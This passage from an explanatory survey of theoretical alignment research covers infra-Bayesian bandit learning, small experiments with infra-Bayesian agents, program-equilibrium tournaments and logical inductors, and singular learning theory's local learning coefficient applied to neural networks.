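This reply works only if the list includes a hypothesis of that kind. Without one, the learner could play the first arm for ever and have no regret by this definition. At least one hypothesis on the list must also be true, so infra-Bayesianism weakens the assumption of realizability but does not remove it. The learner could be held to a stricter benchmark, such as the best choice in hindsight, but Appel and Kosoy cite a theorem that in some reinforcement learning problems of this kind, regret against that benchmark must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

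### Which problems a computer can learn quickly

A regret bound is of little practical use if the learner takes too long to choose an arm. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) gives a fast learner for one class of robust bandits, in which the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball and the hypotheses are again linear equations. Kosoy co-wrote the paper, so it doesn't count as uptake by outsiders.

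The first algorithm keeps a region of arms and average outcomes that it treats as possible. It starts with a small region and picks the arm whose worst outcome within the region is best, which makes it optimistic. It plays that arm for n rounds and averages the results. If the average lies inside the region, the block adds at most about √n to the regret. If the average lies outside, the block may add about n, but the algorithm then enlarges the region, which can happen only about log n times. Over T rounds, at most T/n blocks have averages inside the region, so the total regret is about n log n + T/√n. Setting n to T^(2/3) makes the total regret about T^(2/3) as well.

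A second algorithm stops a block as soon as the results are surprising enough, since a large surprise takes only a few observations to detect. This lowers the regret to order √T, the slowest growth possible. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is about 1,000 instead of 10,000. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement after Kosoy and Pathak gave it their notes. Both algorithms run in time polynomial in T and the size of the problem.

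Small changes to the class make the problem NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for many other problems that have no known fast method. This happens if the outcomes fill a simplex (the generalisation of a triangle) instead of a ball, if the arms fill a polytope with many faces, or if the equations become slightly more complicated. In all these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a case where finding the best arm is easy when the true hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard. NP-hardness concerns the worst instances of a problem, so typical ones may be easier. But a simplex is the natural shape when each outcome is one of a finite list, so the difficulty is not confined to contrived examples.

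*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), which appeared at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, studies a simpler setting with sets of labels instead of sets of distributions. In Python, for instance, a line that starts with "2=" must continue with another "=", but "2==" can continue in many ways. The learner predicts a set of labels, and its prediction is correct if the set contains the next label and no label that the true hypothesis rules out.

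In the classical theory, where each input has one correct label, the number of mistakes in N rounds either stays below a fixed limit or can reach N. Kosoy proved that ambiguous learning has a third possibility, growth of about √N. For example, inputs of one unknown type might always get the label 1, while all other types can get 0 or 1. A learner that answers "0 or 1" for the special type is wrong every time, but can't detect the error because the labels it sees are consistent with its answer.

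With 10,000 rounds, the learner can start by giving that answer for every type. If a type's first 100 appearances all have the label 1, the learner switches to "1" for that type, and switches back if it ever sees a 0. It makes at most 100 mistakes on the special type. Each other type causes at most one mistake, and only after 100 appearances, so 10,000 rounds allow at most 100 of these mistakes.

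### From learning theory to alignment

These results belong to a wider programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. AIXI has several problems besides realizability. It needs unlimited computing power, and its goals depend only on its own observations, whereas people care about things they never see. It also offers no way to recognise which other physical systems are agents or what they want.

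Kosoy hopes that solving these problems will lead to alignment. Regret bounds would indicate what an AI system can learn, including about human values, and how much data it needs. A theory of which systems are agents would let an AI system treat its user as an agent and infer the user's goals. Kosoy has proposed a protocol for this called Physicalist Superimitation. Researchers could then try to prove, within a mathematical model, that a system following the protocol is aligned. They would still have to check that the model's assumptions hold in practice. A proof that a cryptographic system is secure, for example, may assume that passwords are hard to guess, so it does not protect someone who uses their birthday.

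The bandit results are an early step towards this. In a bandit problem, no choice does permanent harm, because the same arms with the same guarantees are available in the next round. Real environments contain traps, actions that nobody can undo. If one of two actions leads to permanent disaster and the agent cannot tell which, it cannot have low regret in both possible worlds. One direction in the agenda is to start from actions known to be safe and use them to discover others. In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but thought it much harder to say whether it would do so in time.

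The difficulty of the original posts is less of an obstacle now, because Gelb's introduction, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, leaves affine measures until the last of its five parts. The results on bandits and ambiguous learning don't need affine measures, since credal sets or plain sets of labels are enough. These results are easier to read as a consequence, but the general infradistribution, the most distinctive part of the theory, has so far played little part in the theory's learning results.

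A more basic objection is that the most capable AI systems are neural networks, and none of these theorems is about them. The infra-Bayesian agents that Aryal and colleagues built in 2026 handle only small bandit and Newcomb problems. Kosoy gives deep learning theory a low priority because many academics already work on it and because breakthroughs there could make AI systems much more capable. Kosoy also argues that experiments alone cannot show whether a result will hold for new designs and larger systems. Even an informal grasp of the right theory would help, Kosoy argues, just as concepts such as heat and work help engineers design engines.

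None of this is evidence that trained networks behave like infra-Bayesian agents. To build an agent to the theory's specification instead, developers would need learning algorithms that are both general and fast, and the NP-hardness results show that making an algorithm even slightly more general can make it slow.

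## What happened when the theories were run as small programs

A theorem about an ideal agent leaves open whether a computer can work out the agent's choices and whether a simpler agent would make the same ones. Small programs now exist for infra-Bayesianism, cooperation between programs and logical induction, and they give some evidence on both questions.

### An infra-Bayesian agent

To run an infra-Bayesian agent on a computer, Aryal and colleagues had to store infradistributions, which can contain infinitely many affine measures. The agent only needs the corners of an infradistribution, because the lowest value always occurs at one of them. Updating on an observation never creates new corners, so the agent can store a short list of corners and revise it. In each round, it calculates the worst-case value of every candidate policy and follows the one with the highest.

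An infra-Bayesian agent with a single affine measure has no worst case to consider, so it should behave exactly like a Bayesian agent. Aryal and colleagues gave both agents the same hypotheses, prior and random seeds in four two-armed bandits, and their regret curves were identical. This result confirms that the code is right but doesn't show whether the theory is useful.

The next test had two arms whose chances of giving a reward could change every round in an unknown and possibly adversarial way. The first arm's chance stayed between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 per round, compared with 0.3 for the first. Its regret can reach 0.3 per round, if the chances are 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second. An agent that always pulls the first arm can have a regret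 of 0.5 per round, if the chances are 0.3 and 0.8.

Each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one extreme combination of chances, and some of those combinations favour the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm. It would expect 0.5 from the first arm and 0.6 from the second, so ordinary averaging does just as well here.

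In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. Let p be the probability that the agent takes only the opaque box, and α the predictor's accuracy, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfection. The predictor reads the agent's policy and fills the box with probability

q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

The agent gets $10 whenever the box is full and another $1 whenever it takes both, so its expected reward is

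10q + (1 − p) = (20α − 11)p + 11 − 10α.

The reward rises with p if 20α is greater than 11, so the break-even accuracy is 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, taking one box earns $9 on average, compared with $2 for taking both. The agent chose the best policy at every accuracy tested.

Infra-Bayesianism contributed little to this result. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so each policy had a single known value and there was no worst case to guard against. Any program that maximises the formula over p will get the same result. The agent succeeds because it evaluates whole policies and accounts for how the predictor responds to them.

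### The trap bandit

The most informative experiment has one arm that gives 1 point with probability 0.7 and another that gives 1 point with probability 0.3. The agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world that is all it has to learn, but in a risky world the better arm also occasionally deducts 1,000 points.

All the agents initially gave each arm an equal probability of being better. The Bayesian agents also had a prior probability that the world was risky. The infra-Bayesian agent had no such prior and planned for the worse of the two kinds of world. A greedy agent always picks the arm that currently looks best.

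| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

When most worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent with the correct prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. The two performed very differently only when the Bayesian agent was almost certain, wrongly, that the world was safe. Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts on it, hardly helped, and its catastrophe rate with the wrong prior was 0.645.

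The regret figures fit runs of 100 pulls in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe. In a risky world, the agent then loses an average of 10 points per pull to the trap. A Bayesian agent that gives a risky world probability r expects 0.7 − 10r from the trapped arm and 0.3 from the other, so it should avoid the trapped arm if r is above 4%. Even a prior of 10% would have made the agent avoid it, though that prior is still far too low when 99% of worlds are risky.

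When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the worse arm about 99 times out of 100, losing 0.4 points each time. Its caution lost it about 39 points per run. The Bayesian agent's catastrophe rate was 0.015, which at 1,000 points per catastrophe is an average loss of only about 15 points per run. The caution would be worthwhile only to someone who considers a catastrophe worse than a 1,000-point loss.

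The worst-case rule changed the agent's behaviour and removed the need to guess how common risky worlds are. But a Bayesian agent with a pessimistic prior would have behaved much the same way. The designers also had to decide to use probabilities for which arm is better and worst-case treatment for whether there is a trap. The result depends on that decision as much as a Bayesian agent's result depends on its prior.

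The program handles only stateless problems, in which an action doesn't change the situation the agent faces next. It also needs a small set of hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues leave problems with several steps to future work, though these are where offsets, which keep an infra-Bayesian agent following its plan after it makes an observation, should matter most. They report that regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They measure regret against the best policy for the true world, a stricter benchmark than the worst-case one in Kosoy's theorems.

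### Tournaments between programs

Matches between modal agents are easy to compute, but ordinary programs aren't written as formulas of provability logic. In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a tournament for ordinary programs on LessWrong. Each entry received its opponent's source code and played one round of the prisoner's dilemma. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included a sample entry that runs the opponent's code against a program that always cooperates, and cooperates if the opponent cooperates in that run.

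*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports 21 entries, of which the top three ignored their opponents' code and acted at random. The winning program defected about 80% of the time and scored 39 points. Each pair met only once, so luck mattered a great deal. Three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28, even though they played identically.

A reader then ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores. The original winner fell to third place with 34.95 points. The new leader, with 37.08, cooperated only with the three unconditional cooperators. Against everyone else it waited nine seconds and then defected, so that opponents that tried to simulate it would run out of time and score nothing. The runner-up was supposed to copy its opponent's move after checking that the opponent had simulated it, but in the original tournament it never cooperated. With so many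 careless cooperators, mostly defecting was a good strategy. The tournament did not test Löb's theorem, because searching for the relevant proofs would have been far too slow.

Duclaux and colleagues avoided that problem in 2026 by proving the result of each match instead of playing it. They then used the results to study a population drawn from eight programs, including DupocBot, their name for FairBot with a limited proof budget. Programs met at random, and those that earned more than average became more common.

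Every simulated population ended in full cooperation, although there were also equilibria in which everyone defects. DupocBot was the only survivor in some populations, but in most it coexisted with CooperateBot and a version of tit for tat. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appeared in all of them. This is because DupocBot can't be exploited, whereas other programs in the set can exploit both CooperateBot and the tit-for-tat program.

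Two of the 64 entries in the table of results, along with their mirror images, depend on the unsolved problem about the length of proofs. With the opposite answer to that problem, 95.9% of the simulated populations still reach full cooperation. The theory matters here because Löb's theorem establishes that DupocBot cooperates with itself. But the eight programs include neither CliqueBot nor Oesterheld's simulation-based program, so the study doesn't compare proofs with the simpler ways of getting cooperation.

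### Language models as players and judges

A language model can read a program and predict what it will do without proving anything. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner tested this on 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of them, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and still 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

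They also had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play each other. After each match of ten rounds, each copy saw the other's code and could rewrite its own. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat. The models still responded to each other, and more than nine in ten later programs showed some reaction to the opponent's previous one. But the models read each other's code between matches, and the programs they wrote relied on the history of play.

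The experiment did not use provability logic and gave little reason to use it. Tit for tat works in a game of several rounds because a player can punish defection in the next round. Barasz and colleagues wanted cooperation in a single round, where such punishment is impossible.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* presents language models as a practical substitute for formal proof. In its experiments, o4-mini wrote the two players' programs in turn, each in response to the other's code, and revised them after seeing error messages and scores. In three simple games with identical payoffs for both players, the programs reached the best outcome within one update. In a harder task, in which two agents must meet to collect food on a grid, performance was unstable and fell in the later stages. None of these games gives a player a reason to betray the other, so they don't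 test the problem that FairBot solves either.

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, replaced programs with short English documents, one for each of nine strategies. One player, the dictator, either split 60 units equally with the other player or took everything. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' documents and decided which choice the dictator's document implied. Every strategy played both roles against every strategy, including itself.

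A strategy called Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it, came first with 59.06 points. A strategy that also takes from anyone who is generous to exploiters, much as PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, earned 59.01. Always sharing earned 48.08, and always taking came last with 40.43. Two other models judged the same matches and agreed with 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions.

When Mirror plays against itself, its rule is consistent with both copies sharing and with both taking. FairBot's match against itself looks equally undetermined, but Löb's theorem shows that both copies cooperate if their budgets are large enough. In Glass's game, the language model judging the match determines the outcome, which was mutual sharing. Glass describes this as a feature of the arena rather than of the strategy, so a judge with a different disposition could produce mutual taking from the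 same documents. The clearest advantage of the proof-based approach in these studies is that FairBot's cooperation with itself does not depend on a judge.

### Running a logical inductor

Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* implements the logical induction algorithm directly, except that the user supplies a trader with each new observation, whereas the original algorithm lists every efficiently computable trader. This change makes the program possible to run, but it protects the prices only against exploitation by the traders supplied. Its developer put simplicity ahead of efficiency.

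The example that comes with the code makes two updates. After the first, the price of "the sky is blue" is $1 and the price of "the sky is blue or the sky is green" is $0, although the first sentence implies the second. Anyone who sold a share of the first and bought a share of the second at those prices would be certain to gain at least $1. The second update swaps the two prices, which removes the contradiction.

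The logical induction criterion allows such mistakes on any finite number of days, so two updates cannot show whether the program would learn anything useful. The example shows that a computer can carry out the steps, but it doesn't include a task for comparing the program with a simpler method.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a more practical design, which trains a language model against a small neural network that acts as a trader. The model assigns probabilities to related claims, many of them about fictional things so that it can't rely on memorised facts. Training rewards the trader for finding a set of bets that makes a profit however the claims turn out, while the model learns to do its ordinary task and leave the trader as little profit as possible. If a model misuses the word "larger", for example, it might give high probabilities to "A is larger than B" and "B is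 larger than C" but a low one to "A is larger than C", and the trader could profit from the inconsistency.

This design resembles a logical inductor, with a trader looking for errors and a forecaster adjusting its prices. But the trader looks for a guaranteed profit on a limited set of bets, which is closer to the Dutch book of Ramsey and de Finetti than to unlimited profit over time. The design needs only this older, simpler idea, not the theorems about how prices behave in the limit.

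## How singular learning theory turns algebraic geometry into a measure of trained networks

Singular learning theory applies to statistical models already in use, including neural networks. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient, measures how much room there is around a good setting of the weights for other settings that are nearly as good.

### Why classical statistics fails for neural networks

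A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of its parameters. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, call a model regular if different settings give different distributions and every small change to the parameters has a first-order effect on the distribution. A model that fails either condition is singular.

A straight line fitted to data is a regular model, because any change to its slope or intercept gives a different line. Different weights can give a neural network the same output, which makes it a singular model. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the output unchanged. So does changing a neuron's incoming weights when its outgoing weights are all zero.

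The network y = a·tanh(bx) has a single neuron, and tanh is an S-shaped function that passes through zero. If the correct output is always zero, the network's output is correct whenever a = 0 or b = 0, and near a = b = 0 the loss is roughly proportional to a²b², as in Levine's toy case. These best settings form two lines, and the point where they cross is singular because the set does not look like a single smooth curve there.

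Classical statistics treats the loss near its minimum as a quadratic bowl and the posterior (the distribution over parameters after seeing the data) as a bell curve. One result is the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a model with d parameters by (d/2) log n after n examples. (All logarithms here are natural.) Watanabe (2022) explains in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* that no bell curve approximates the posterior at a singularity, so the classical results no longer follow. Hoogland points out in the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025) that the classical formula gives no reason to expect a network with a billion parameters to do well on new data, yet such networks do.

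### Measuring the volume of good parameters

Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. The loss here is an average over all possible data rather than over the training examples. Watanabe proved that as ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so many settings remain nearly as good as the best.

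Suppose a regular model has loss w₁² + ... + w_d². The parameter settings with loss below ε fill a d-dimensional ball of radius √ε. The volume of such a ball is proportional to the dth power of its radius, so V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2.

Now suppose the loss is (u + v)². Only the sum of the two parameters matters, so the settings with loss below ε fill a strip around the line u = −v. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, which gives λ = 1/2, as if the model had one parameter.

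If the loss is u²v², the good settings form a cross whose arms narrow away from the centre. The cross covers a share √ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)) of the square where u and v lie between −1 and 1. The exponent is 1/2 again, but the extra logarithm makes the multiplicity 2.

| Loss | λ | m | Share of the square with loss below 0.01 | Below 0.0001 | Below 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1 | 1 | 0.79% | 0.0079% | 0.000079% |
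| (u + v)² | 1/2 | 1 | 9.8% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| u²v² | 1/2 | 2 | 33% | 5.6% | 0.79% |

One can read 2λ as an effective number of parameters. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify a parameter setting with half the error.

The coefficient depends on the data as well as on the network. In the example with tanh, λ is 1/2 if the correct output is always zero. If the correct output is tanh(x), only two settings produce it, a = b = 1 and a = b = −1. The loss is shaped like an ordinary bowl around each, so λ is 1.

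A smooth, reversible change of parameters leaves λ the same, but it can change older measures of flatness, which are based on the curvature of the loss. In many networks, for example, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it changes the curvature but not the outputs or λ.

### Resolution of singularities

In most models, the best parameters form a far more complicated set than two crossing lines, and nobody can calculate the volume directly. Watanabe solved this with a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. It applies when the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. The theorem guarantees a change of coordinates that makes the loss a product of powers of the new coordinates near each point.

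The basic step, a blow-up, replaces a point with all the directions through it. For the loss u² + v², set u = s and v = st, so that t is the slope of the line from the origin. The loss becomes s²(1 + t²). The factor 1 + t² is never zero, so only s² determines how the loss vanishes. A small patch of the (s, t) plane maps to a patch of the (u, v) plane with |s| times the area.

In general, the loss takes the form s₁^(2k₁) ··· s_d^(2k_d) and the volume factor the form |s₁|^(h₁) ··· |s_d|^(h_d), each multiplied by a function that is never zero. Each coordinate with k above zero gives a value (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest of these values is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. In the example, s has k = 1 and h = 1, so λ = 1, which agrees with d/2. The loss u²v² already has the required form. Both coordinates have k = 1 and h = 0, so both give 1/2, which means λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

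The method also works when the answer is not obvious. If the loss is (u² − v³)², the best settings form a curve with a sharp point, or cusp, at the origin. Substituting u = s³t and v = s² turns the loss into s¹²(t² − 1)² and gives a volume factor proportional to s⁴. The candidate coefficient for s is (4 + 1)/12 = 5/12, and the coefficient for the smooth part of the curve is 1/2. Because 5/12 is smaller, most of the low-loss volume is near the cusp when ε is small enough.

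Watanabe also needed the theorem to handle sampling error. A model is trained on only a sample, so its training loss differs randomly from the true average loss. The classical method divides this difference by the square root of the excess loss, which gives 0/0 at the best settings. In the new coordinates, the common factors cancel and the ratio has a well-defined limit.

Hironaka's theorem guarantees that suitable coordinates exist, but finding them for a particular network is hard. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives upper bounds because general formulas for these networks are largely unknown. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, give a formula for small networks whose neurons square their inputs. With d inputs, p outputs and K neurons,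 the typical coefficient is K(d + p − 1)/2, up to a ceiling. Each neuron has d + p weights, but doubling its incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by four leaves the network's output unchanged, so each neuron adds only (d + p − 1)/2 to the coefficient. A network with 14 inputs, 7 outputs and 10 neurons has 210 weights and a coefficient of 100, only slightly below the regular value of 105. Special solutions, such as those that leave some neurons unused, can have much lower coefficients.

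### The free energy formula

Suppose a Bayesian learner measures loss by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, as language models do in training. The free energy F of a region of parameter space is the negative logarithm of the region's weight in the posterior, before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. The learner prefers the region with the lowest free energy. After n examples,

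F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded random term,

where L is the training loss at the best point in the region.

The second term comes from the volume of settings near the minimum. A setting whose loss exceeds the minimum by x has its weight multiplied by e^(−nx), so only settings within about 1/n of the minimum contribute much. Their volume is roughly n^(−λ), whose negative logarithm is λ log n. In a regular model with d parameters, this is the classical penalty, (d/2) log n. Watanabe also proved that a Bayesian learner's expected loss on new data exceeds the minimum by about λ/n, so λ replaces d/2 in both formulas.

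Suppose a simple solution's loss is 0.01 higher than a complex one's, but its coefficient is 10 lower. Its extra loss adds 0.01n to its free energy, and its lower coefficient subtracts 10 log n.

| Examples (n) | Cost of the higher loss | Saving from the lower coefficient | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 69 | Simple |
| 8,000 | 80 | 90 | Simple |
| 9,118 | 91 | 91 | Neither |
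| 10,000 | 100 | 92 | Complex |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 115 | Complex |

The preference switches near n = 9,100. The change is abrupt because free energy is a logarithm, so the difference of 8 at 10,000 examples means odds of about 3,000 to 1. The calculation leaves out the smaller terms, which can move the switch. For example, a difference of 10 in the bounded terms would move it by roughly 1,100 examples.

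If the two solutions had the same loss, more data would strengthen the preference for the simple one, whose odds would grow as n¹⁰.

### The local coefficient and its estimator

Watanabe's coefficient describes the best settings in the whole parameter space, but training usually ends at one of many imperfect solutions. Lau and colleagues therefore restricted the volume V(ε) to a small ball around the trained weights. The exponent for this restricted volume is the local learning coefficient (LLC).

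Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions, but a random sample of nearby settings is enough. Suppose the sampler picks settings with probability proportional to e^(−tx), where x is the excess loss. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the average excess loss in the sample is λ/t, so multiplying that average by t gives λ. In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), Watanabe had shown that t = n/log n is a suitable choice and that the method works even if the true distribution is unknown. Lau and colleagues adapted it to a single trained network:

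1. Start at the trained weights.
2. Take a small step that lowers the loss on a random batch of examples, add random noise to every weight, and pull the weights slightly back towards their starting point.
3. Repeat this many times and record the loss.
4. Subtract the loss at the starting point from the average recorded loss, and multiply by n/log n.

With 10,000 examples, n/log n is about 1,086. If the noise raises the loss by 0.05 on average, the estimate is about 54. Each sample takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step.

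Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies by a matrix. Miki Aoyagi had worked out exact coefficients for these, and the estimates matched them in networks with up to 100 million parameters. For most other networks no exact value is known, so they prefer to compare estimates between similar networks. The estimator also uses a pull towards the starting point in place of the ball in the definition. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the two give the same coefficient, but have not proved it.

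### From training data to behaviour

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue for using singular learning theory in alignment on the grounds that training data shape the loss landscape, the landscape shapes the internal structure a network develops, and that structure determines what the network does with unfamiliar inputs. Developers mostly work at the two ends of this chain, by choosing data and testing behaviour.

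Wang and Murfet give the example of a network that must decide whether a string of brackets is properly nested. One algorithm checks the nesting, while another only compares the counts of opening and closing brackets. The two algorithms give different answers for "())(", which has equal counts but is wrongly nested. If the training data contain no such string, both achieve perfect loss, and the free energy formula predicts that a Bayesian learner will prefer the one with the lower LLC. Developers who want the nesting algorithm could then look for changes to the data that raise the LLC of the counting algorithm. Wang and Murfet report that reweighting the examples shifted the share of networks that learned each algorithm.

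Data on which the intended solution has the lowest loss may not be enough either. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider a case where that solution is complex and a simpler, misaligned one does almost as well. With the numbers in the table above, a Bayesian learner would prefer the misaligned solution until it had seen about 9,100 examples. They think this is a realistic danger because human values are complex, so many datasets may allow a simplistic substitute.

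The data determine the loss landscape by definition. Wang and Murfet use the name Structural Bayesianism for the further hypothesis that the landscape near the trained weights reveals a network's internal structure. A single local learning coefficient (LLC) could not reveal much of this structure, because very different algorithms can have the same LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore also measure how separate parts of a network respond to small changes in the data.

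### Which functions count as simple

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks do well on new data. Most of the functions that fit a large network's training examples would do badly on new data, yet training tends to find ones that do well, presumably because it favours simple functions. But a low learning coefficient means only that many nearby weights give almost the same result. Whether the function is simple in any ordinary sense depends on how the network maps weights to functions.

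Skalse's example is a learner that fits polynomials of the form

θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

Both the constant 1 and x⁴ fit the single data point x = 1, y = 1. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lower learning coefficient, λ, because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged. This seems mistaken. If the inputs vary enough to distinguish the polynomials, each of the five terms contributes 1/2 to λ, whether or not its true value is zero, so every polynomial in the family has λ = 5/2. The multiplicity slightly favours the constant, since a product of several parameters can be zero in more ways than it can equal one.

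The general point still holds, and Lau and colleagues give a valid example of it. A model with one parameter w between 0 and 1 computes w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. If f₁ is correct, the loss near w = 1 is quadratic and λ is 1/2. If f₂ is correct, the loss near w = 0 is proportional to w¹⁶ and λ is 1/16. The model is therefore biased towards the lookup table.

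In the discussion under Skalse's post, Murfet separated two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than examples can do well on new data at all, which Murfet thought singular learning theory came close to answering, apart from some technical gaps. The second is why neural networks in particular do well on natural data. The theory reduces this to why their learning coefficients are low on such data, which Murfet agreed was unresolved. Murfet also accepted that some introductions to the theory had misled readers on this point, and thought the theory was most valuable for explaining sudden changes during training. Skalse agreed that it might help there.

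Skalse prefers another explanation, that randomly chosen weights are exponentially more likely to give simple functions than complex ones, and that training resembles a random choice among the weights that fit the data. Skalse argues that if this is right, the algebraic geometry is unnecessary. Patrick Foré of the University of Amsterdam replied in a comment on the post that this explanation is also a theory of singular models, and that researchers could study how it relates to the learning coefficient.

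Both sides expect low coefficients to go with simple functions in real networks. Lau and colleagues' informal reason is that a network's weights are more like a program's source code than a dial that selects between two ready-made functions. Nobody has proved this connection, but the alignment argument depends on something like it to predict which unintended solutions a network is more likely to learn.

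### How much data the theory needs

Watanabe's formulas become exact only as the number of examples goes to infinity. Skalse objects that classical theory already explains why a learner succeeds with unlimited data, so the puzzle is why one succeeds with limited data. Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that, for a large network, the amount of data needed to guarantee that the formulas hold might grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

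Part of the problem is that tiny imperfections destroy singularities. Adding 10⁻¹²(u² + v²) to the loss u²v² turns it into a bowl at the origin, which raises the exact learning coefficient λ from 1/2 to 1. But the added term has no visible effect until there are about a trillion examples, and with less data the learner behaves as if λ were still 1/2. Real networks usually only approximate a neat solution, so their exact coefficients may be a poor guide to how they learn from the data they have.

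Vaintrob's evidence includes a network that learns addition modulo p. An existing theory of this network, which experiments confirm, attributes most of its free energy to the many ways its neurons' weights can vary at random, rather than to a single singularity. Watanabe's theorem requires λ to be rational, but the corresponding quantity for this network need not be.

Vaintrob still thinks the estimates can be useful, even when the theorem about singularities does not explain them. In the example above, sampling with an ordinary amount of data would give an estimate near 1/2, which correctly describes the landscape at that scale. Vaintrob proposes calling such quantities by their names in physics, where the LLC estimate corresponds to a heat capacity. A more direct response is to prove results for finite data, and *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026)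 develops a framework for doing so.

### Gradient descent and the posterior

Skalse does not consider the mismatch between Bayesian learning and gradient descent a serious weakness, since experiments suggest the two usually find similar functions. Wang and Murfet are more cautious and call the correspondence "a hypothesis rather than a theorem". Hoogland makes predictions for the Bayesian learner and then tests them on networks trained in the usual way.

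The hardest cases for the correspondence concern timing. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does badly on new data for a long time, then abruptly improves. The free energy formula allows sudden switches only as the number of examples grows, whereas in grokking the dataset stays the same. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that more training steps may act like more data. Cullen and colleagues instead use the LLC to determine which solution a Bayesian learner would prefer, and treat when gradient descent reaches it as a separate question that the theory does not answer.

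During the long delay, the network has memorised its examples, although a solution with a lower LLC fits them about equally well. Gradient descent can therefore remain for a long time at a solution with lower posterior probability than the alternative. For alignment, this means that even if the training data are chosen to make the intended solution preferable, the network may not have reached it when training stops.

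## What singular learning theory has found in trained language models

Researchers have used the LLC and related estimates on networks from toy models to a reward model with 9 billion weights. Most of this work comes from Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and their collaborators, who brought the theory into alignment. Two other groups have tested it, one on small networks that learn modular addition and the other on a language model with a billion weights.

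The experiments differ in how strongly they support the theory. An estimate that changes when a network is already known to have learned something is weak evidence, because many quantities change at such moments. Predicting a change is stronger evidence, and using the theory to alter what a network learns is stronger still.

### Stages of training in small transformers

The standard language model design is the transformer, a stack of layers that each contain attention heads and usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and MLPs process each position separately.

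In one of the first studies, Hoogland and five colleagues tracked the LLC while training small transformers, including one with two layers, 16 attention heads and 3 million weights. According to Cullen and colleagues, changes in the LLC curve corresponded to new linguistic abilities and helped to show when certain circuits began to form. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out an identifiable task. The induction circuit, for example, continues repeated phrases. If a text contains "the cat" and later "the", heads in the second layer find the earlier "the" and copy the word that followed it.

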